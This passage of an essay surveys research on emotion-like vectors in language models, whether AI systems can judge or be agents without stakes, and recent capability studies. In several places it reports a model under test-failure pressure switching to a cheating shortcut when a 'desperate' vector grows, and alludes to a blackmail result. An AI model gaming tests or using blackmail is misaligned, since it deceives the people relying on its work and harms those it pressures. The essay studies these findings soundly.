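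A bigger limitation is that the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. That is usually the user's emotion when the model reads a user's message, and a character's when it writes a story. The model uses the same vectors for everyone. The researchers found no set reserved for Claude, and got very similar results when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". They also tried to detect a lasting mood that a speaker might have without showing it. Their method worked on dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion.

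The model can still keep track of a character's emotions by looking back at earlier text, so a steady mood in a long conversation could be the same emotion concept becoming active again at each step. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

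*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) doubts that even this much belongs to the system itself. Human writing is full of connections between fear, anger and shame, and a model trained on it may learn those connections without having any emotions. Steering doesn't rule this out, because a model uses concepts to predict text, and changing a concept will change the text either way. Better evidence would be a state that changes with the system's own history and circumstances in ways that the human concepts in its training data can't fully explain.

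The coding session may be the best candidate, since the shrinking token budget was the model's own. But a model writing a story about a programmer near a deadline would probably show the same pattern. A helpful test would be to steer with a concept that isn't an emotion, such as "deadline". If that increased cheating just as much, there would be less reason to single out emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that models represent many other concepts similarly, and do not claim that emotions have a special status.

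They reject the idea that this is "just" character simulation, though, and I think they are right as far as behaviour is concerned.

An assistant does its work by playing a character, so whatever shapes the character also shapes the emails and code it writes.

### What other researchers found

Other researchers have found similar vectors in other models, but have tested their effects on behaviour much less. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the work on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but did no steering. In Claude, the vectors had differed most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same emotions. In the open models, the correlation reached 0.76 and 0.83. A second axis, from calm to intense emotions, was much weaker and depended on which model had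 written the stories.

Hollowell followed Anthropic's method more closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude and testing an open model, Gemma 2 27B, that had only been pre-trained. The correlation for pleasantness was 0.72. Because this model had no assistant training, such training can't explain the arrangement of the vectors. Much of that arrangement was already present in the numbers that represent single words before the model processes them. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the arrangement mainly as a check on their method.

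Hollowell also examined where in ordinary documents each vector was most active. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the strongest response was to a number, punctuation mark, space or function word. The top passages as a whole were usually about the right emotion, although a patent for a combustion engine was among them for both "desperate" and "surprised". Every vector was clearly more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. So the vectors are fairly good at finding emotional passages, but the word with the strongest response is a poor guide to what the vector represents.

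Steering also works in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion vectors in nine models from five families, and steering changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion weights. It also had odd side effects, such as Chinese words and emoji in the output, so not all of its effects resemble those of an emotion.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested how specific such effects are to emotion. They had two small Qwen models classify tweets as positive or negative after removing either the part of the activations that carried eight emotions or a random part, with changes of about the same size. Removing the emotional part lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points more than removing the random part. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and could have been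 due to chance. They conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". This finding calls for caution about tweet classification in small models, but it is not a failed replication of the blackmail result.

Some evidence comes from behaviour alone. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* credits Soligo and colleagues with finding that Gemma 3 acts more and more frustrated and distressed when users keep rejecting its answers. Hollowell adds that in that study the pre-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally prone to distress, and that later training increased it in Gemma. Developers' choices therefore partly determine how distressed a model seems.

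### Do these states do what emotions do?

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that a system might have emotions without a body or conscious feeling. They ask instead whether its states serve to interpret situations flexibly and to reorganise how it processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee. They think the evidence for flexible interpretation is mixed, and that Anthropic's study doesn't show this kind of reorganisation.

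On the first job, they object that each emotion seems to have one consistent pattern in Claude, while in humans the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations. But averaging 1,200 stories gives one pattern per emotion however much the stories differ, so the resulting vectors don't show that Claude's states are uniform.

Their second objection is stronger, though perhaps overstated. They argue that the structure of each computation is fixed, so emotion vectors affect the output only as any other feature of the context would. An emotion vector can't make a model run its layers faster. But what a transformer attends to depends on its activations, and a model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. Steering along the pattern from the maze study reportedly changed how often models backtracked, which sounds like a change in processing. Nobody seems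 to have tested whether emotion vectors narrow a model's attention the way fear narrows a person's.

How closely current systems match human emotion depends on the function, and the evidence for a match is best for ranking options. Emotion vectors predict which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and changing the vectors changes its preferences. However, the model was choosing between short descriptions and its choices had no consequences for it, and Elliot was also good at hypothetical choices.

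In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to build something like Damasio's somatic markers into a very small model, Gemma 3 1B. Software stored the model's emotional activations during an experience and partly restored them when a similar situation came up. The model made good choices 52% of the time with only a written description of what had happened before, and 80% of the time with both the description and the restored activations. The activations alone did not help. The result suggests that an artificial marker can make a model more likely to act on what it knows, at least in one small model. It doesn't show that models already have such markers, since Glover had to add them.

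Emotion also interrupts what people are doing, which was central to Simon's theory. When Sonnet 4.5's code kept failing the tests, "desperate" became more active and the model switched from an honest approach to a shortcut, which is at least a shift in priorities. *AI Wellbeing*, a study from the Center for AI Safety, reports that models try to end bad experiences when they get the chance, and that different measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more as models get larger. But a model can react only to what reaches its context window, so other software would have to pass on a fire alarm, for example.

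Emotion-like states persist less in models than emotions do in people. Someone who has narrowly avoided a car crash may be jumpy for hours, even while thinking about something else. Gemma's growing distress looks similar, but its context window contains all the earlier rejections, so it may be reacting to all of them each time it responds. When the session ends, the activations are gone. A note in the agent's files could record that a customer was furious, and reading it might activate the same vectors again. Glover's software did roughly the same thing more directly.

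Emotion also affects what people learn. A bad surprise can change how someone behaves for years. In a model with frozen weights, even an extremely active "desperate" vector does not change the weights. Reward changes them during training, but, as the discarded value function showed, the signal that drives these changes can be entirely outside the model. In Cursor's system for updating Composer, part of that signal comes from users' dissatisfaction. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of slides, suggests that a state may count as an evaluation even after training has ended. That seems reasonable, since a person who could no longer learn from fear could still be afraid.

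Human emotions also help regulate the body. Fear raises the heart rate and releases hormones, and these changes then affect how the person feels and acts. Nothing in a language model corresponds to this. A model uses up its token budget a little as a body uses up energy, but the "desperate" vector does nothing to replenish it. If Damasio's "as if" loop is real, a brain can get some of the benefits of emotion without a bodily reaction each time. That would suggest a model may not need a body to rank its options well, although the brain, unlike the model, still has a body to keep alive.

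## Must a system have something at stake to be an agent or to judge?

Elliot went bankrupt when his business failed. A language model that had recommended the same business would have lost nothing, because its weights would be unchanged and it has no money, reputation or body to damage. Some philosophers think a system with nothing at stake cannot judge, and some think it cannot even be an agent, however good its answers are.

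### Caring whether one is right

The American philosopher John Haugeland summed up the problem as "computers don't give a damn." According to Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI*, one of his reasons was that some stories make sense only to a reader who understands guilt, shame or embarrassment. Someone translating such a story into German has to see what is embarrassing about it to choose the right words. Haugeland thought computers couldn't do this because they have no sense of self that embarrassment could diminish.

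Recent evidence counts against this as a claim about performance. Language models now translate awkward anecdotes quite well, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors respond to emotions that a text never names. But Haugeland sets out a deeper argument in a 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis). It starts from the question of how anything can be right or wrong about the world.

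Haugeland's example is science. A theory permits some experimental results and rules out others, so scientists always risk getting a result that contradicts what they believe. Haugeland argues that nobody could be a scientist without caring about such conflicts. Usually scientists can resolve them by checking the equipment and the calculations. Sometimes years of checking don't help, and a scientist has to consider giving up the whole theory. Haugeland calls both the checking and the willingness to face that possibility responsibility, and thinks that without it a person's thoughts would not really be *about* anything. The word "fire" on an alarm panel is about fire only because people use it that way, and on this view the same is true of a model's sentences.

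He was "quite confident" that computing machines could not take responsibility. A person can refuse to follow a rule because it is wrong, whereas a computer runs whichever program has the highest priority.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this line of thought in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls the calculation that computers do superbly "reckoning". Judgement, he argues, also requires a commitment to getting the world right. Someone with this commitment distinguishes their picture of the world from the world itself and corrects the picture when the two conflict. For example, a driver who sees that a bridge has collapsed will brake, even if the satnav still shows the bridge. The satnav will keep showing it until someone corrects the map, and has nothing at stake if the map is wrong.

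### Norms that come from staying alive

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) suggests where caring comes from, although its subject is agency, not judgement. The paper starts from the idea that an agent does something by itself according to its own goals or norms, and derives three conditions from it. The system must mark itself off as an individual and be the source of its activity, and that activity must be subject to norms that the system itself generates. The paper tests these conditions on several cases.

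| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve its own norms? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell passively absorbing a useful substance | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

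The second condition is harder to state precisely than it looks. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but only the diver has acted. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

$S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change the other. The third is asymmetrical, because during some period $T$ the system changes one of the conditions, $p$. In the diver's case, the leg muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then causes the fall.

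The third condition is that an agent's activity must help to keep the agent going, which gives the agent something at stake. A bacterium has to keep taking in food and repairing its membrane or it will fall apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. By contrast, 20 degrees is the right temperature for a thermostat only because someone chose that setting. The account doesn't require an agent to be alive, as Tomczyk also points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*.

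*Transforming Agency* (2024), which Barandiaran co-wrote, extends this idea to habits and identities that people keep up by acting on them. Someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher will work hard to get a paragraph right, even though their life doesn't depend on it. The paper applies the three conditions to language models and finds that the models fail them. It is unclear whether the individual would be the input, the network or the hardware. Nothing about the model is precarious, and its developers choose what they train it to do. It also acts only in response to a prompt. Adding memory, planning and tools lets an agent initiate more of its own activity, but doesn't give it norms of its own.

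Reasoning models often stop partway and correct themselves, so one of the supporting claims, that a model never "realizes" its mistakes unless someone prompts it, is out of date. However, the main objection still applies, because the standard they correct themselves against comes from their training.

### Machines that could be damaged

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose building machines that have something at stake. They complain that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" Living things have an overall goal of staying alive, which they pursue by keeping their temperature, energy and other conditions within safe limits. Damasio thinks feelings are how a mind registers whether this is going well. The proposed machines would regulate themselves in a similar way, perhaps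 with soft bodies, and might come to care about what they do.

Three years later, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a very simple version in software. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, which could also alter its learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes the weights. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At intervals, such as every 100 digits, the software tested the latest digit's effect and accepted it only if it would make the network more accurate on recent examples. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping labels, so that images of a 0 might suddenly count as 9s.

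An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one when the labels never changed. But when labels were swapped every 100 digits, the ordinary network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

This shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, but it is much weaker evidence that having something at stake helps. Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically. They could also have used the same software to test higher and lower rates directly, without treating the digits as food or poison. And in the published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the network's guess rather than the true label, so a network that mistakes poison for food doesn't get poisoned.

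### The argument in steps

None of these philosophers gives exactly the following argument, but it combines their strongest points:

1. A system has norms of its own only if it has something to lose by failing to meet them.
2. Current AI systems have nothing to lose. People maintain them and choose their objectives.
3. So nothing matters to current AI systems.
4. A system to which nothing matters cannot care whether it is right about the world.
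5. A system that cannot care whether it is right cannot judge.
6. So current AI systems cannot judge. They produce outputs that people then judge.

Evidence that emotion-like states affect a model's behaviour doesn't show that anything is good or bad *for* the model. Training changes a model that does badly, but the model hasn't obviously suffered a loss. Neither is clearly a reason to reject the second step, so we can suppose, for the sake of argument, that nothing matters to the model.

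The fifth step is the most disputed. Chen and colleagues' Oracle, which only answers questions, could be an excellent adviser with no interests at all. If its advice took account of every relevant fact and changed when the facts changed, it is not obvious what caring would add. The step is appealing because some people judge badly when they don't care, such as a bored inspector who signs off a building without looking at the wiring. But we can't infer much from that inspector about a system that always looks at the wiring, for whatever reason.

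### Agents with nothing to lose

A similar dispute exists about agency, where the replies are better developed. Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if attributing goals to it helps people predict and understand its behaviour. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of a chess program, whose next moves are easier to predict if we assume it aims to capture the queen. Attributing goals to a pocket calculator doesn't help, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. On this view, a coding agent that tries one repair after another until the tests pass has goals, whether or not it has anything to lose.

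Barandiaran and colleagues would object that this makes agency depend on an observer. They want the system itself to determine its boundary with its environment. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) doubt that this is possible. They argue that each of the three conditions can be assessed only relative to a frame of reference, such as a choice of where to draw the system's boundary. This may be less of a problem for a bacterium, whose membrane is an obvious boundary, than for an AI agent whose model, notes and tools may be on different computers.

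Patrick Butlin's test for whether a system has goals depends on how the system learned. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given answers. A spam filter trained by supervised learning learns to classify each email correctly, and how it classifies one email needn't affect which email comes next. A system trained by reinforcement learning to play a game may have to give up a piece now to win later. It learns to use the effects of its own actions on what happens next, and Butlin thinks this is enough to give it goals. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), he adds that some systems can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because they use a model of their environment to compare what would follow from different actions.

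A language model that only learned to predict text from a fixed collection would presumably fail this test. Current coding agents have a better claim, since developers train many of them with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. To meet the test, the training has to make the result of an action affect what the system does, whether or not that result matters to the system.

Dung thinks "Is it an agent?" is too crude a question and instead scores systems on five dimensions. The table gives Dung's view of a plain chatbot, followed by an assessment on the same dimensions of a coding agent that starts work on a schedule.

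| Dimension | Plain chatbot | Scheduled coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking or maintaining certain states | Some, such as accurate prediction of text | Yes, for example getting the tests to pass |
| Autonomy: starting its own activity and learning about the world | Very little, since it waits for a prompt | Some, though a person set the schedule |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help | Very little, since a person has to act on its text | Yes, at least in software |
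| Planning: making decisions that depend on each other over time | Limited, especially across conversations | Often hours of connected work |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons that it can reflect on | Unclear | Unclear |

A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, scores low on efficacy but high on everything else. This seems more accurate than calling them either a full agent or no agent. Having something at stake isn't one of the five dimensions. Someone could add it as a sixth, but then a bacterium would score higher than a coding agent on that dimension and lower on planning, and neither score would show which of them was "really" an agent.

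Recent papers on language model agents differ about what the agents lack. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems pursue pre-programmed objectives within rigid boundaries and can't reflect critically on themselves. The objection about objectives fits a chess program better than an agent that takes on whatever goal a user describes, although the user's goal isn't the agent's own either. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, have the more practical worry that an agent built on a language model may behave differently after a small change of wording, and may not stay the same system between occasions even with external memory. They recommend measuring how stable its identity is before, during and after use. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring how consistent an agent's preferences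 are, how long it can work without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. Better engineering could change all these properties without giving an agent anything at stake.

None of Dung's dimensions requires consciousness by definition, so an argument that language models aren't conscious need not count against their agency. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, gives such an argument by comparing a frozen language model with a look-up table, like Maudlin's, that has the same outputs. If a theory counts only the model as conscious, Hoel thinks the behavioural evidence contradicts it, because the two behave identically. If the theory counts both as conscious, it depends on behaviour alone and no test of behaviour could refute it. Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory makes frozen models conscious. The argument doesn't apply to people, because they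 keep learning and a fixed table can't substitute for something that changes with experience. Learning within the context window doesn't exempt a model, because Hoel counts the earlier text as part of the input. The argument's weakest point is its assumption that only behaviour can be evidence of consciousness, since there might be good reasons for a theory to depend on what happens inside a system. Even if the argument succeeds, it makes continual learning necessary for consciousness, not for intelligence. Hoel writes of language models "despite their intelligence", and suggests only that their trouble adapting to new situations may be connected to their lack of consciousness.

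### Who gets a hospital bed?

The disputed step is easier to assess in a case where lives depend on good judgement, such as triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Haugeland's remark to argue against trusting software with life-and-death decisions, including medical ones, and adds that computers can't understand that lives and resources run out.

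*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes several systems trained on past pneumonia cases to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked.

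Invented figures show how this could go wrong. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 20% would die if the hospital sent them home. Among other patients, 10% die with ordinary care. A system that uses only the observed death rates will rank the patients with asthma as the safest group. If the hospital follows that ranking, it will send home the patients who most need hospital care.

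Smith could call this reckoning without judgement, because the system's conclusion matched the records but was wrong about the patients. Caring can be useful because it makes people check their conclusions. A doctor who dreaded sending someone home to die would probably have asked how asthma could protect anyone.

But the system made this mistake because it had learned to predict who died given the treatment they received, when the hospital needed to know who would die without it. A caring doctor who knew nothing about asthma and had only the same table of deaths could make the same mistake. Developers could correct it in several ways without giving the system anything to lose. They could include the treatments in the data and train the system to predict who would die without them. A current language model, trained on a great deal of text about asthma, may well flag the odd result, and developers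 could reward it for doing so.

Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed. One is more likely to die without it, and the other is more likely to recover with it. No formula settles who should get the bed, and the numbers may leave out something a good doctor would notice, such as a patient looking much worse than their test results suggest. A system without stakes might apply its usual score and stop there, as tired doctors also do. Training could reward a system for asking someone to examine the patient again, saying that the score doesn't fit the case, and changing its recommendation when new facts come in.

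Haugeland's second kind of responsibility is the hardest to train. If a new disease makes the whole scoring method misleading, a system that learned by getting good scores may have learned the wrong lesson. It would have to question the standard it was trained to meet. Whether training on varied cases can teach this in general is an open question. That uncertainty is the best reason so far to think that caring might be an enabling requirement for some kinds of judgement.

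It is not clear that stakes would help, though. A bacterium's need for sugar gives it a standard for its own survival, and a triage system that had to keep itself running would have a similar standard. Neither standard determines which patient should get the bed. The doctor's own life isn't at risk, and a doctor who is afraid of a lawsuit may order tests that the patient doesn't need. Courts disqualify judges who have a financial interest in a case. People want a judge to be committed to getting the answer right and to have nothing to gain from either answer. This counts against the first step of the argument as well as the fifth, because even people can be committed to a standard without having anything to lose.

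A defender of Haugeland or Smith could accept all this and still deny that a flawless triage system judges, because it isn't committed to anything. No record of good decisions could refute the claim that commitment is part of what judgement is, but that claim would also give no reason to expect a single bad decision. If better training can remove every mistake that the lack of stakes seems to cause, then having something at stake isn't part of what good judgement is in the sense that matters to a patient, which is deciding well where no rule settles the matter.

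Commitment may matter more for responsibility. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada calls an agent morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could qualify. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), some think a sufficiently complex organisation would be enough, while others require consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. If a patient dies after being sent home, the family may want someone to explain the decision and answer for it. It is hard to see how a system to which nothing matters could answer for a decision. A hospital might therefore make a named doctor answerable for every triage decision, even if the system made fewer mistakes than the doctor.

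## What can systems with these gaps do, and where do the gaps show?

Other people, or a program such as Lean, can check every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody has to answer for it in the way someone has to answer for hospital software that sends the wrong patient home. This may be part of the reason systems with nothing at stake have gone so far in mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded this as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though a computer can quickly check a solution.

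### A calculation with no shortcut

The theorem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through both for the grid whose rows are 1, 2, 3, then 4, 5, 6, then 7, 8, 9:

$$\det = 1(5\cdot 9 - 6\cdot 8) - 2(4\cdot 9 - 6\cdot 7) + 3(4\cdot 8 - 5\cdot 7) = 0$$

$$\text{perm} = 1(5\cdot 9 + 6\cdot 8) + 2(4\cdot 9 + 6\cdot 7) + 3(4\cdot 8 + 5\cdot 7) = 450$$

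The first is the determinant. The second, the permanent, is the same without the minus signs. For a grid with 20 rows, either formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations, but nobody had found a similar one for the permanent. The new proofs show that no such shortcut can work using only addition and multiplication.

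According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations for a grid with $n$ rows must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. A polynomial such as $n^5$ equals $e^{5 \log n}$. Whatever number replaces the 5, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually grows larger, so no polynomial is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations, so the true number could be far higher than either proof shows.

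An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Tom Gur of Cambridge University thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. The report doesn't mention whether Anthropic trained the model further while it worked on the problem. If Anthropic did, the proof would be partly a result of that training. The Jacobian counterexample is therefore clearer evidence of what a model with frozen weights can do.

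The gaps have little chance to affect work like this. The question has been the same for decades, nobody sets a deadline, and there is no client with unwritten preferences. A model can also write down the results it has proved and rely on them later, because they stay true.

### Tasks that take people days

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that can be written as

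$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes people, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time. If $b$ is 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. These hours measure how long people take, and the model usually finishes much faster.

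*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. But if those human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. A tenfold increase in human time also isn't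 equally difficult for AI at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Even a 12-hour task takes a person more than a working day, so they would have to remember the first day's work when they resumed on the second. A model can evidently finish the same task without that kind of memory, using its context window and notes. However, a task that a computer can mark needs a clear definition of success, which many jobs lack.

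### Choosing the next experiment

Much of research is deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from programming skill, using eight new machine-learning problems. The model under test writes no experiment code. It describes an experiment to a second agent, which runs it and reports the result. The model then chooses another experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, to work under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

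The main score compares computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model scores 2. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months. Similarly, experience improved the speed of Qin and colleagues' agents more than the quality of their work.

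An attempt at a TasteVal problem can last five days, and a model that learned nothing from its early experiments would waste most of that time. So Opus 5.5 must learn a good deal from its own results without any change to its weights. TasteVal doesn't measure whether working on one problem makes it better at the next.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck, and it rarely abandoned an idea halfway through. Haugeland might have expected this of a system that doesn't care whether it is right. But it could also be a habit that one line of instructions would correct. Running Fable with and without that line would be an easy way to find out.

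One of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments gives some support to the second explanation. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, instead of sitting idle. It began to write down numerical predictions and list the conditions under which it would cancel a run. The extra thinking had made it more careful without giving it anything to lose. Its score rose by 38%, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

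The problems in TasteVal are unusually tidy, because the model can always check its current score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen the scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for components that didn't exist in the research literature and found none. The experts' submissions had none either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive.

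### Choosing the question

Picking a problem worth solving is a different skill, and models seem to be worse at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and researchers were estimated to agree with each other 77% of the time. METR's November tests included similar tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

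Two studies from November 2026 disagree about whether AI models are weaker at choosing what to research or how to research it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in four areas of computer science went on to publish. The models were reasonably good at finding the directions that researchers pursued, but much worse at turning them into the same concrete approaches. The studies may disagree because of how they judged the models, since a brilliant approach that nobody else tried would count against a model in *IdeaTaste*.

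The lack of continual learning could explain some of this. A researcher's sense of what is worth doing comes partly from years of watching projects fail, including many that nobody wrote up. But developers also find it harder to train a model on such choices, because it may take years to learn whether a question was a good one. Giving a model a laboratory's private record of failed projects would help to separate these explanations. If its choices improved a lot, the model had lacked experience; otherwise, it probably couldn't use the experience it was given.

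### Revising the same program

A weakness that is harmless in a one-day task may do damage over many rounds of work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 coding agents 36 programs to write in stages, 196 in all. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation. One program searches through source code. At first it has to handle only Python files, then two more languages, then more complicated searches, and finally another three languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the program at the first stage will have to rewrite much of it later.

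No agent got through any program without an error. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. This scoring is strict, because one early mistake can cause every later stage to fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of the main features at 67% of stages. But across all the agents, the share of stages at which they passed those tests fell from 65% at the start of a program to 36% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues cite another test, EvoClaw, in which the pass rate fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code.

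The code also became harder to work with. To measure this, the researchers gave each function in a program a "mass":

$$\text{mass} = \text{number of paths} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

The paths are the different routes the computer can take through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 24 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 240. If the rest of the program is four functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each, their masses add up to 80, and the erosion is 240/320, or 0.75.

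| | Agents' programs | 473 human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share of code that is repetitive or wasteful | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| How often erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The human projects are a useful comparison but not a fair one, because nobody asked human programmers to do the same 36 tasks. The projects are public programs that people kept maintaining, often in teams, and one step in their history isn't the same amount of work as one stage in the test. The agents tested are also no longer the newest, and models like GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

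Poor memory almost certainly causes some of the decline, because the test withholds the earlier conversation, whereas programmers who return to their own code usually remember why they wrote it that way. But an agent can see that a function is too long without remembering anything. One function by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, and any competent programmer new to the code would have wanted to break it up. The agent kept adding the next feature instead, which looks more like weak prioritizing, or like the result of training that rewards a model for passing the current tests and never has it maintain the code afterwards.

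When Orlanski and colleagues gave the agents a list of bad habits to avoid, average erosion fell by 34% to 58% in three models. But only GPT-5.4's code improved from the first stage to the last, so the instructions mostly gave the agents a cleaner start. To find out how much memory contributes, someone could run the same agent with its full history, with only a page of notes on its design decisions, and with neither. It would be even better to compare the agents with a series of human programmers, each taking over the code at a new stage without meeting the previous one.

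### Ordinary work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do their own staff's work, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's summary of that report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

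The 46% is surprisingly low, because under METR's formula a model with a 27-hour horizon and a $b$ of 1 should succeed on 90% of three-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Horizons estimated in METR's style were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates come from models' general benchmark scores, not from METR's measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But a factor of 33 is too large to come only from the timing errors that ErnestScribbler examined.

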